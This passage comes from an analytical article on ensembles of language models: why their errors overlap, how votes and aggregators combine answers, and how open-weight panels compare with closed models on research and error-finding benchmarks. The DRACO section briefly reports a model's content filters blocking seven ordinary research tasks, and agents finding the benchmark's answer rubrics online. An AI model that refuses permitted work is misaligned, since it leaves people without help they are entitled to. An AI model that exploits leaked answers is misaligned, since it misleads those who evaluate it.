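0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Under the same assumptions, accuracy rises to 83.7% with five models and 92.2% with eleven, and it approaches 100% as the number grows. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result for human voters in 1785. The effect reverses when the voters are wrong more often than right, so a vote among three models that are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time. Weaker models can also make the vote less accurate than the best model alone. If independent models are right 80%, 60% and 60% of the time, their vote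 is right 74.4% of the time.

Now suppose that on 60% of the questions all three models give the same answer for a common reason, such as a claim they all learned from the same web pages. This shared answer is right 70% of the time. On the other 40% of questions the models are still independent. Each model alone still scores 70%, but the vote scores

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.784 = 0.734.

The gain has shrunk from 8.4 points to 3.4. Adding models helps only on the independent questions, so accuracy cannot exceed 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 82%, however many models are added. On the remaining 18% of questions, every model gives the same wrong answer.

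This example assumes that all models are equally accurate, that they do equally well on both kinds of question, and that their answers are either identical or completely independent. Real models overlap by degrees. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe this with a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty U that all models share, and each model j has its own luck ξⱼ. Both follow a standard normal distribution. Model j answers wrongly when

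√ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

falls below a threshold, which is set to match the model's known error rate. The number ρ runs from 0 (independent models) to 1 (models that always fail together). For an unlimited number of models with accuracy α above one half, even the best possible way of combining the answers leaves an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.55 for twelve open-weight and closed models on medical questions. At that value, models that are each right 70% of the time can never exceed 76%. For judging whether film reviews are positive, they estimated 0.90, which would put the limit at 71%.

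### How much errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models on a leaderboard for open models, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Among 71 open-weight and closed models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

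Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and even models with nothing in common would tend to choose them. Agreement above that baseline therefore does not show why the models agree. The reason makes no difference to a vote, since a plausible wrong option collects votes either way.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differ. On Helm, when one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate, the pair's agreement on wrong answers was 5.5 points higher. The benchmark may explain part of this, because the questions that strong models still miss may be more likely to have a wrong official answer. If the pattern is real and continues, mixing different models will bring smaller gains as the models improve.

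Some open-weight models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, and a program marked each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. GLM-5.1 received the same mark as its predecessor GLM-5 on 80.0% of the questions, and the same mark as Qwen 3.6-Plus, a rival company's model that the study lists as open-weight, on 80.1%. GLM-5 and Qwen 3.6-Plus matched on 77.8%. Each of the three answered about a third of the guideline questions correctly, so if their results were independent, any two would match on fewer than 60%. However, these figures count shared successes as well as shared mistakes, and cover only three of the study's five open-weight models.

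It is less clear whether choosing models from different developers helps. In the medical test by Turkmen and colleagues, ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) found no such difference. It tested nine open-weight models with at most three billion parameters, six from Alibaba's Qwen family and the others OLMo-2-1B, Granite-3.3-2B and EuroLLM-1.7B. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than would be expected if their errors were independent, by 10.3 percentage points for models from the same family and 11.6 for models from different families.

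The two studies are hard to compare. Nine models make only 36 pairs, the Qwen models included mathematics and coding specialists that differ from other Qwen models, and EuroLLM scored no better than chance. But Kim and colleagues, with far more pairs, also found only a modest effect: sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on wrong answers on the open leaderboard and 2.2 points more on Helm. Choosing a model from a different developer is therefore a reasonable first guess at a useful partner, but it doesn't replace comparing the models' actual errors.

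### Why models make the same mistakes

Shared ancestry is the clearest cause of shared mistakes. On Helm, two Llama models, one of which Meta had apparently built from a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Common training data is another likely cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites experiments in which models repeated factual errors from their training text. Two models trained on the same false page can therefore both repeat its errors, but these experiments did not measure how many shared mistakes arise this way. The paper also notes that later training removes some common misconceptions.

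Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which could spread mistakes from one company's models to another's. A model can learn to reproduce other models' judgments from their outputs. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) trained the open-weight Qwen3-8B to imitate how five closed models together ranked the sentences of web articles. On new articles, its rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with theirs. But it is conjecture that such training explains the overlap among released models. Testing this would require knowing what each model was trained on, and none of the sixteen open releases that Mozilla checked came with a full account of its data.

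*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible explanations, but tests none of them. The correlations also overstate the flaws the models share. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, they are off by the same amount in the same direction whatever happens, so their errors correlate perfectly.

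If models lacked the same knowledge, their answers to questions that depend on it should tend to be right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for this pattern across 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came from a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and stayed with those letters when Ali reordered the options. Only a marginal pattern remained after stricter scoring, and Ali traced it to two pairs of near-duplicate models and to Llama-3.2-1B. Some apparent overlap in mistakes can therefore come from how small models handle multiple-choice tests, and it may not carry over to questions without options.

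### What the panel contains and what a combiner can recover

A method that returns one member's answer unchanged can score no higher than the pooled score, which is the share of questions that at least one member gets right. In the cancer study, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 34.2% of the questions correctly, and the pooled score of all nine models was 57.9%. The nine included three other closed models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, along with Qwen 3.6-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7. The limit for an ensemble of only the open-weight models is therefore at most 57.9% and probably lower.

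Shared difficulty accounts for most of the questions that all nine models missed. On the 1,586 questions based on treatment guidelines, the models' individual scores ranged from 16% to 37%. If they had failed independently, no model would have been right on only 4.4% of the questions (the product of their failure rates). The actual figure was 35.7%. The models did worst when a patient had to move to a different part of the guideline. For 77% of those questions, no model gave the right answer.

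On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, the pooled score can greatly overstate a panel's knowledge, because lucky guesses count as correct. Nine models that guess at random among four options would have a pooled score of 1 − 0.75⁹, or 92.5%. The nine small models in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* had pooled scores of 93% to 96% on three benchmarks of this kind, so those scores alone are little evidence of knowledge.

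In *OrchSLM*, Zhang and Yao (2026) compared pooled scores with what a combiner could recover. Their panel had seven open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3.5-mini and Ministral 8B. The models answered without seeing one another's work. For each question, Zhang and Yao drew 20 answers per model from a stored set of 50 and used a formula to choose the answer with the most support. The formula either weighted the models equally or gave more weight to those known to be more accurate.

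| Benchmark | Best single model | Equal weights | Weights by accuracy | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 73.4% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.9% | 90.5% | 91.7% | 97.6% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 40.2% | 39.1% | 43.3% | 78.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.6% | 63.0% | 64.0% | 84.2% |

Even with the best settings that Zhang and Yao found, the combination beat the best single model by at most 3.1 points. On GPQA, the pooled score, which counts a question as correct if any model answers it correctly, was 35 points higher than the best combined result. But GPQA has four options per question, so seven random guessers would have a pooled score of 86.7%. This is higher than the real models' score because independent guesses spread across the options, while the real models often chose the same wrong one. Much of the 35-point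 gap is therefore probably luck that no combiner could exploit. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, and seven guessers would get only about 52% there, so more of its gap is likely to be knowledge that the formula failed to use.

Majority voting loses correct answers that only a minority of models give. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, nine models scored 63.0% by voting on 1,560 questions, although the best of them, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 75.0% alone. The correct answer had the most votes on 61% of the questions. On another 33%, at least one model gave the correct answer but it did not win outright, and voting selected it on only 6% of these questions.

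Weighting the votes partly solves the problem. For independent models on yes-or-no questions, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). In the earlier example, the 80% model gets a weight of 1.39 and each 60% model gets 0.41, so the two weaker models can no longer outvote the strong one. It would take four of them to do that. The vote's accuracy returns to 80%, which is no better than the strong model alone.

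Rozza and colleagues estimated the weights without an answer key. They first assumed that all models were equally reliable, found the answer to each question that was most probably correct, and re-estimated each model's reliability from how often it gave those answers. They repeated this until the estimates settled. They also used eight answers per model to account for cases where a model's answers to the same question differed. The method scored 76.9%, about two points above the best single model and about as good as using weights based on the correct answers. It chose the correct answer on 56% of the questions where that answer had not won outright.

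Most of that gain came from school arithmetic, where Qwen2.5-3B was weak and the much smaller OLMo-2-1B was the best member. Using the best model for each benchmark would have scored 76.3%, nearly as much. The method also treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so in principle models that share a mistake can make one another look trustworthy.

A language model acting as a judge has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues used models in place of an answer key to grade other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. It also marked down better models when they were right and it was wrong.

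*Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in a system built for BioASQ, a yearly contest in answering biomedical questions. A judge chose among answers from three closed models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. On short factual questions, the judge's choices scored 0.672, while always using one particular model scored 0.678. On summaries, the judge's choices scored 0.459, while always using the best single model scored 0.465.

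These differences are tiny, since the test had about 95 factual questions and 0.006 is roughly half a question. Galat and Rizoiu also identified the best model from the same results, which favors the fixed choice. The judge was probably no worse than the best model, but it was no better, despite the extra calls. Galat and Rizoiu recommend this comparison as a routine check on any judge, and they replaced their own judge.

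A judge can also succeed if it draws on independent evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and agreement among different models decided which solution to return. This worked better than choosing the most common answer or relying on a single model's verdict on every benchmark that was not already nearly solved. On one set of problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, it reached the pooled score of the twelve solutions.

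Methods that write a new answer can exceed the pooled score, as the mixture of agents did when it combined six poor replies about becoming an author into a better one. Galat and Rizoiu give an example in which the correct answer is a list of two items, A and C. One model answers A and B, and another answers B and C. A judge that picks either list gets only one of the correct items. Merging the lists gives both correct items, but also the wrong item B.

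Their test showed the same trade-off. Merging lists from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 found 65.3% of the correct items, compared with 64.4% for GPT-5.5 alone. But the merged lists also contained more wrong items, and on a measure that counts both missed and wrong items, GPT-5.5 alone scored higher, 0.652 to 0.619. Merging can't help in this way on yes-or-no questions, because both possible answers are already known.

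### When weaker models beat the best one

Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that a group of weaker models did better than the strongest model at predicting which sentences of a web article readers would highlight. Five closed models ranked the sentences of 112 articles by how likely readers were to highlight them. The study scored each ranking by average precision, a measure of how well it matched the sentences that a random half of the readers had highlighted most. Ranking sentences by their position in the article scored 0.241, and using the highlights of the other half of the readers as the prediction scored 0.444.

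The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.348. Nakayashiki and Watanabe averaged the rankings of the other four models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and added a bonus for sentences near the top of the article. This combination scored 0.357, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the score to 0.363. Averaging can reduce errors more in rankings than in yes-or-no answers, because a sentence that one model ranks too high moves only part of the way up the combined list.

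The four weaker models' lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is smaller than the study's main comparison suggests. In that comparison, Gemini receives the same position bonus as the four models, and they lead by a clear 0.021. But the bonus lowered Gemini's score to about 0.336, and against Gemini without it the four models lead by only about 0.01. The evidence is stronger that all five models together do better than Gemini. They beat Gemini without the bonus by 0.016, and by 0.018 in a second test, which Nakayashiki and Watanabe had planned in advance, on 217 other articles.

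The quality of the members still mattered. Without the two Gemini models, the remaining three and the position bonus scored 0.349, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. All the models that ranked for these combinations were closed, so the result shows that weaker models can jointly beat a stronger one, but not that open-weight models can jointly beat a closed frontier model.

### Choosing the members

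If models failed independently, choosing would be easy. Turkmen and colleagues prove that the best panel of a given size would then consist of the most accurate models. Because real errors overlap, the second-best model may add little to the best one, while a somewhat weaker model with different errors adds more. Their method starts with the most accurate model and keeps adding the one that contributes the most new information about the correct answer. They express the gain from adding model j to a panel S as

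I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S).

Here Y is the correct answer, X is the models' answers, E is their errors, and I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term raises the estimated gain for accurate models, and the second lowers it for models that repeat what the panel already provides. The third corrects that reduction, which would otherwise be too large for similar models. For an exact copy of a panel's only member, the three terms add up to zero, as they should. The formula holds when the models' errors do not depend on which answer is correct, so in practice Turkmen and colleagues estimate the gain directly from sample questions.

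On medical questions converted to yes-or-no form, this method chose the closed models GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight models Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2, and a statistical rule combined their answers. Five-model panels chosen this way had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for panels of the most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. A method that used only the first two terms added much weaker models for variety, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. These differences are small. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9%, so careful selection made the ensemble slightly better than its best member, while choosing by accuracy alone did not.

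The cancer study shows that a model's rank can understate its value to a panel. MiniMax M2.7 came fifth on the guideline questions, but of the 2,005 questions, it solved 57 that no other model did, the most of any model. Adding it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the pooled score from 34.2% to 45.3%, the largest increase from any second model. GLM-5.1 came second on the guideline questions but solved only 19 that no other model did.

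Adding models to a panel can make it less accurate. In *OrchSLM*, the pooled score rose with every added model, but the combined accuracy usually peaked at three or four members. Further models added some correct answers but also more votes for wrong ones. Larger panels are also harder to learn to combine. Thirteen models that answer yes or no can produce 2¹³ = 8,192 different patterns of answers, and Turkmen and colleagues had only 8,000 questions to learn what each pattern meant. On general-knowledge questions, their full panel of thirteen had an error rate of about 17%, compared with 14% for a well-chosen panel of six.

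Zhang and Yao suggest testing directly whether a model belongs in an ensemble by removing it, running the ensemble again and comparing the accuracy. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, removing some models left accuracy unchanged or raised it, even though those models often supported the chosen answer. The test takes little compute when the ensemble only counts stored answers, since no model has to run again. It requires questions that resemble the intended task and have known answers, and a separate set of questions to confirm the choice, because the ensemble that does best on one sample may owe part of its lead to chance.

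## How close have ensembles come on questions and research tasks?

In 2024, an ensemble made only of open-weight models beat GPT-4o on the preference benchmark AlpacaEval. Newer tests use harder tasks and check the answers more closely, but few exclude closed models from the ensemble. In a widely quoted 2026 result, the cheap panel from OpenRouter's Fusion service came within a point of Claude Fable 5 on web research. One of the panel's three models was closed, and so was the aggregator. In the nearest thing to a fully open test, six open-weight models together found slightly fewer errors in mathematics papers than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found alone.

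### The DRACO benchmark

OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 deep research tasks from the AI search company Perplexity. In a deep research task, a model searches the web in many steps and writes a report with sources. According to *DRACO* (2026), Perplexity started with a sample of 1,000 difficult requests from its users in September and October 2025, counting a request as difficult if the user had reacted badly to an answer. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific and demanding, for example by adding a professional role for the user, a longer time period or a comparison between several companies. The 100 tasks left after filtering cover ten fields, including finance, law, medicine and product comparison.

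Each task has its own marking rubric, with 39 criteria on average. About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, and the rest concern depth of analysis, presentation and citations. Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and engineers, developed the rubrics with help from a language model. They revised about 45% of the tasks or their rubrics because Perplexity's own research system had scored above 90% on them.

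Every criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the report should contain and negative for an error. A grader, which is also a language model, decides which criteria the report meets. The score for a task is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights),

and any result below 0% or above 100% counts as 0% or 100%. Suppose the positive weights add up to 200. A report that meets criteria worth 130 but also contains an error with a weight of −10 scores 120/200, or 60%. Errors outside medicine typically cost 10 to 25, while a dangerous medical recommendation can cost 500.

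These rubrics mostly reward completeness, since only 415 of the 3,934 criteria are negative. For factual accuracy, a task has an average of 20.1 positive criteria and 0.4 negative ones. A report gains points for every expected fact it includes, but loses none for a made-up fact unless that fact matches a negative criterion. This helps ensembles, because an aggregator with three reports can collect facts that any one of the models missed.

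The software around a model also has a large effect on its score. In Perplexity's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8% with ordinary search and code tools, while Perplexity's research system scored 70.5% using the same model. Perplexity made both DRACO and the winning system, so the exact difference deserves some caution. Still, DRACO scores are comparable only between models with the same tools and grader. When Perplexity tried three graders, the scores changed but the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

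### Fusion's result in June 2026

OpenRouter announced its main results on 12 June. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the cheap panel scored 64.7% at half the cost of Claude Fable 5, which scored 65.3% alone. The panel consisted of two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 combined their reports into the final one. According to Thomas, every model had web search, a tool for reading web pages and a command line, whether it worked alone or in a panel. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded every report three times, and OpenRouter averaged the results.

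DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open-weight member, scored 60.3% alone. The share of the gap closed is therefore

(64.7 − 60.3) / (65.3 − 60.3) = 4.4 / 5.0 = 88%.

This share is for a mixed ensemble, and it is unclear from the scores how much of the 4.4 points came from the closed models. Opus 4.8 wrote every final report and scored 65.5% when it combined two of its own reports, without any open-weight model.

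Thomas argues that DRACO's penalties prevent a model from raising its score by padding its reports. The penalties do help to some extent, especially in medicine. But DRACO has so few negative criteria for facts that it barely measures the overall reliability of the facts in a report, so part of the panel's advantage may come from listing more of them.

DeepSeek beat GPT-5.5 (60.0%) and Opus 4.8 (58.8%), and Fable 5 was the only closed model ahead of it. One user doubted this result in a discussion that tdchaitanya (2026) started on the forum Hacker News, and Thomas also called it surprising. Thomas suspects that the fixed limit on tool calls lowered Opus 4.8's score, because the model seems to do better with more time and searches. If he is right, the gap between open-weight and closed models would be wider without the limit, and the panel would have made up a smaller share of it.

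DeepSeek has done well on another research benchmark, however. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) gave agents health questions and scored the facts in their conclusions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when facts are missing or wrong ones are included. With web access, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.445 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.469, while OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.508. That closed system dates from 2025, so it is older than the two open-weight models. OpenRouter did not report a DRACO score for GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 also beats DeepSeek on DRACO, the panel's gain over the best single open-weight model is smaller than 4.4 points.

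Fable 5's 65.3% is an average over 93 tasks, because its content filters blocked the other seven. OpenRouter left those seven out rather than let Opus 4.8 answer them. The cheap panel's score covers all 100 tasks. Over all 100, Fable would have scored 60.7% if the blocked tasks had counted as zeros, four points below the panel, and 67.7% if it had scored full marks on them. To equal the panel, it would have needed an average of about 57% on the blocked tasks. The panel's score on the same 93 tasks would allow the best comparison of ability, but Thomas gives only its overall score.

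Leaked answers were also a problem, because DRACO is public and models with web access were finding its rubrics online. Thomas attributes this to ordinary search terms and does not think the models were trying to cheat. OpenRouter blocked the sites that hosted the rubrics, for both searching and reading pages, and all the June results come from runs after this change. A model could still find a copy elsewhere, but the block removes the most obvious source.

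When the health benchmark's creators blocked the agents' access to leaked answers, DeepSeek's score fell from 0.445 to 0.326 and o3-deep-research's from 0.508 to 0.337. The gap between them shrank from 0.063 to 0.011, which is too small for that test to detect. Leaks can therefore change the gap between an open-weight and a closed model as well as raise both scores.

### The lower baseline in May

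The June figures replaced an earlier set. On 29 May, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported 63.8% for the same three panel models, with Gemini 3 Flash as the aggregator. Over the next two weeks, DeepSeek's score alone rose from 40.6% to 60.3%, and Kimi K2.6's rose from 27.3% to 53.7%. The scores of the three closed models in both versions, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each changed by less than two points.

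OpenRouter has not explained the jump in either announcement. The models had no way to run code in May but had a command line in June. In May, Thomas wrote that the missing tool would affect all scores but not the comparison between single models and Fusion. If the tool caused the jump, he was wrong, because it raised the scores of two open-weight models by 20 to 26 points and those of three closed models by almost nothing. The block on rubric sites is an unlikely cause, because removing leaked answers should lower scores. Technical failures in some of the May runs would fit the pattern better, though this is a guess. A failed run ruins a single model's score on a task, whereas an ensemble can still use its other members' reports.

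Whatever the cause, the difference between the May and June baselines affects how much combining models appears to help. In May, the ensemble beat DeepSeek by 23.2 points. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5, then the best single closed model at 60.4%, by 19.8 points, so the ensemble closed 117% of the gap. In June, the ensemble led DeepSeek by 4.4 points, even though its aggregator was now a much stronger model. Its own score had risen by less than a point. If the June baselines are right, most of the gain that OpenRouter announced in May came from the single open-weight models doing unusually badly.

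### TrustedRouter's replication

TrustedRouter, which sells a service that competes with OpenRouter's, repeated the DRACO tests within a week, and its results support the higher baselines. TrustedRouter's *New SOTA* (2026) reports 59.9% for DeepSeek alone and 50.1% for Kimi, both far above the May figures. TrustedRouter has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it published its code, prompts, tool calls and graded answers, so others can check them. It also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, but graded each report only once.

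| Model or ensemble | Weights | OpenRouter, May | OpenRouter, June | TrustedRouter, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 40.6% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 27.3% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 42.0% | 43.1% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 43.5% | 45.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 60.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | – | 58.8% | 60.7% |
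| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | – | 65.3% (93 tasks) | – |
| Cheap panel, combined by Gemini 3 Flash | Mixed | 63.8% | – | – |
| Cheap panel, combined by Opus 4.8 | Mixed | – | 64.7% | 62.6% |

In TrustedRouter's test, the cheap panel scored 62.6%, just below GPT-5.5 alone. It beat DeepSeek by 2.7 points, closing 87% of the 3.1-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5. That share is almost identical to the one from OpenRouter's June figures, but for a different closed model. TrustedRouter gave no score of its own for Fable 5. Using OpenRouter's score of 65.3% for Fable 5, the panel would have closed 50% of a 5.4-point gap, though this mixes results from two different set-ups.

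The replication also gives a rough idea of how precise these scores are, since the two companies' June scores for the same single model differ by 2.2 points on average. The 0.6-point difference between OpenRouter's cheap panel and Fable 5 is therefore too small to establish which did better. The share of the gap that the panel closed is even less certain. If the panel had scored one point lower and Fable 5 one point higher, the share would have been 57% instead of 88%. With both changes reversed, it would have been 135%. It is safer to conclude that the mixed ensemble did somewhat better than DeepSeek alone and roughly as well as the best closed models of June 2026.

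Other companies have repeated OpenRouter's figures without testing them. For example, vLLM cites them in the announcement of its own router as evidence that combining models is useful, and states that they are not its results. These citations add no new measurements to the two sets from OpenRouter and TrustedRouter.

### How much depends on the aggregator

TrustedRouter's best result came from a larger panel of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It scored 70.6% with Opus 4.8 as the aggregator, writing the final report. When TrustedRouter replaced Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 as the aggregator, keeping the panel's reports and the judge's analysis of them the same, the score fell 8.4 points to 62.2%.

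Working alone, GPT-5.5 scored 63.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. So the ability to combine reports differs from the ability to write one, as it did in the 2024 experiments, where the strongest panel member was a mediocre aggregator. With GPT-5.5 in the final role, five models and an extra round of analysis scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 alone. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because DRACO gives points for individual facts, and an aggregator that condenses the reports loses points that a more inclusive one keeps. TrustedRouter did not report testing this explanation.

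The 70.6% score is weak evidence for open weights. TrustedRouter presents it as an argument for them, reasoning that Kimi and DeepSeek learned from different data and so make different mistakes. But OpenRouter's ensemble of three closed models, with the same aggregator, scored 68.3%. The 2.3-point difference is about as large as the usual difference between the two companies' scores for the same model, and the panels differ in other ways too.

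Neither company reported a score with an open-weight aggregator, so their results don't show what open-weight models can do without closed ones. The existing evidence is mixed. If replacing Opus 4.8 as the aggregator lowered the cheap panel's score as much as it lowered the larger panel's, the score would fall from 64.7% to about 56%, below DeepSeek alone. But the ensemble reached 63.8% in May with Gemini 3 Flash as the aggregator, even though that model is weak at research. A developer in the discussion that tdchaitanya started wrote that Qwen, GLM and Kimi models had all been reliable aggregators in his tool, but he gave no scores.

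Operators can also believe an ensemble is cheap and mostly open without noticing that its aggregator is a closed frontier model. In the same discussion, a user who had selected the budget panel found a charge for a call to Claude Opus 4.8, a model he had not chosen and could see only in the logs. A second user reported the same, and a third thought that Opus was the default judge.

### Six open-weight models against GPT-6 Astra

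*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has the closest thing to a contest between open-weight models and a closed frontier model. It presents a family of open models and a benchmark called MathErrataBench. Each model receives the source text of a mathematics preprint and must list the errors it finds, with the location, type, severity and an explanation of each.

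The benchmark contains 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for approximate calculation. The answer key leaves out typos and lists 717 errors, most of them found through corrections that the papers' authors made in later versions. There are 210 broken proof steps, 173 missing or violated assumptions, 224 claims that go further than the mathematics supports, 75 faulty algorithms and 35 other false statements. In one paper, for example, a theorem states that an approximation error shrinks with the fourth power of the step size, but working out the formula gives only the third power.

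The K2 team ran eleven models once on every paper, and GPT-5.6 Luna decided which errors in the answer key each model had found.

| Model | Weights | Errors found (of 717) | Serious errors found (of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 54.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 51.5% | 89.4% |
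| Kimi K3 | Open | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | Open | 36.8% | 63.8% |
| K2-Horizon-375B-A23B | Open | 35.7% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 33.5% | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Closed | 21.6% | 53.2% |

Together, the six open-weight models found 526 different errors, or 73.4% of the total, and GPT-6 Astra found 555. GLM-5.3, the best of the six, found about 369. Pooling therefore closed

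(526 − 369) / (555 − 369) = 157 / 186 = 84%

of the gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra.

That figure is the pooled score of six open-weight models, with no aggregator. Ensembles usually fall short of the pooled score, but here a simple one could reach it by joining the six lists of reported errors. Joining them would not lower the score, because *K2-Horizon* does not penalise a model for reporting errors that are missing from the answer key. If five of the models reported only false alarms on a paper, the pool would still keep every correct report from the sixth.

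Anyone using the joined list would have to spend time checking it. GPT-6 Astra reports about 15 errors per paper and each of the other models reports between 2 and 7, so six of their lists contain 12 to 42 entries before duplicates are removed. The answer key averages 3.6 errors per paper. Some of the other entries may be real errors that nobody has corrected yet, so the number of false alarms is unknown. An aggregator that tried to remove false alarms would almost certainly remove some correct reports too. For example, keeping only errors reported by at least two models would discard any real error that only one model found. A usable open ensemble would therefore probably achieve less than the 84%.

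The lack of a penalty for false alarms also helps GPT-6 Astra. It reports two to seven times as many errors as the other models, which gives it more chances to match the answer key and may explain some of its 26-point lead over GLM-5.3. Deducting points for false alarms could lower both the pool's score and Astra's, but it is impossible to tell which would fall more without data on the wrong reports. The scores are also uncertain because the grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, is an OpenAI model, as is Astra, and the K2 team did not measure whether it favours OpenAI's models.

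The pool of open-weight models found 29 fewer errors than GPT-6 Astra, even though the pool had six runs on each paper and Astra had one. A second run of Astra would probably have found some errors that its first run missed, so the comparison also favors the open-weight models in the number of runs.

The six models together did not find more errors because they often found the same ones. If each had found errors independently at the rate in the table, all six would have missed only about 33 of the 717 errors (4.7%), but they missed 191. The six made about 1,700 correct reports in total, so each error the group found was found by more than three models on average. Some errors are hard for every model, as 72 of the 717 were missed by all eleven, including the closed ones.

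Tasks without answer options seem to cause more of these shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the multiple-choice options from advanced science questions in the GPQA benchmark and had models answer in their own words. The average accuracy of eleven models fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. The models also failed together more often, which lowers the maximum accuracy of any method that selects or votes among their answers. In the open-ended run, only 79 of 130 questions had complete answers from all 18 models. The rest were mostly harder questions, so shared failures are probably more common than the results show.

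The result also depends on which closed model is the target. GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of the other closed models in the table, and without it, a single open-weight model would have nearly matched the closed frontier on this test. GLM-5.3 alone trails Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by less than three points, and it found more serious errors than any of them. The pool of six beats all three by about 20 points. However, Sol and Fable 5.1 might have done better with more effort, because they ran at a medium reasoning setting while the open-weight models ran at their maximum.

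### How rare fully open tests are

Few experiments use only open-weight models. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveyed 151 methods in which models discuss a problem with one another. Of these, 66 used only closed models, 53 mixed closed and open-weight models, and 32 (21%) used only open-weight models. The survey groups methods by whether their models are open or closed, so the 32 include debates between copies of one model and experiments that never compared the result with a closed frontier model.

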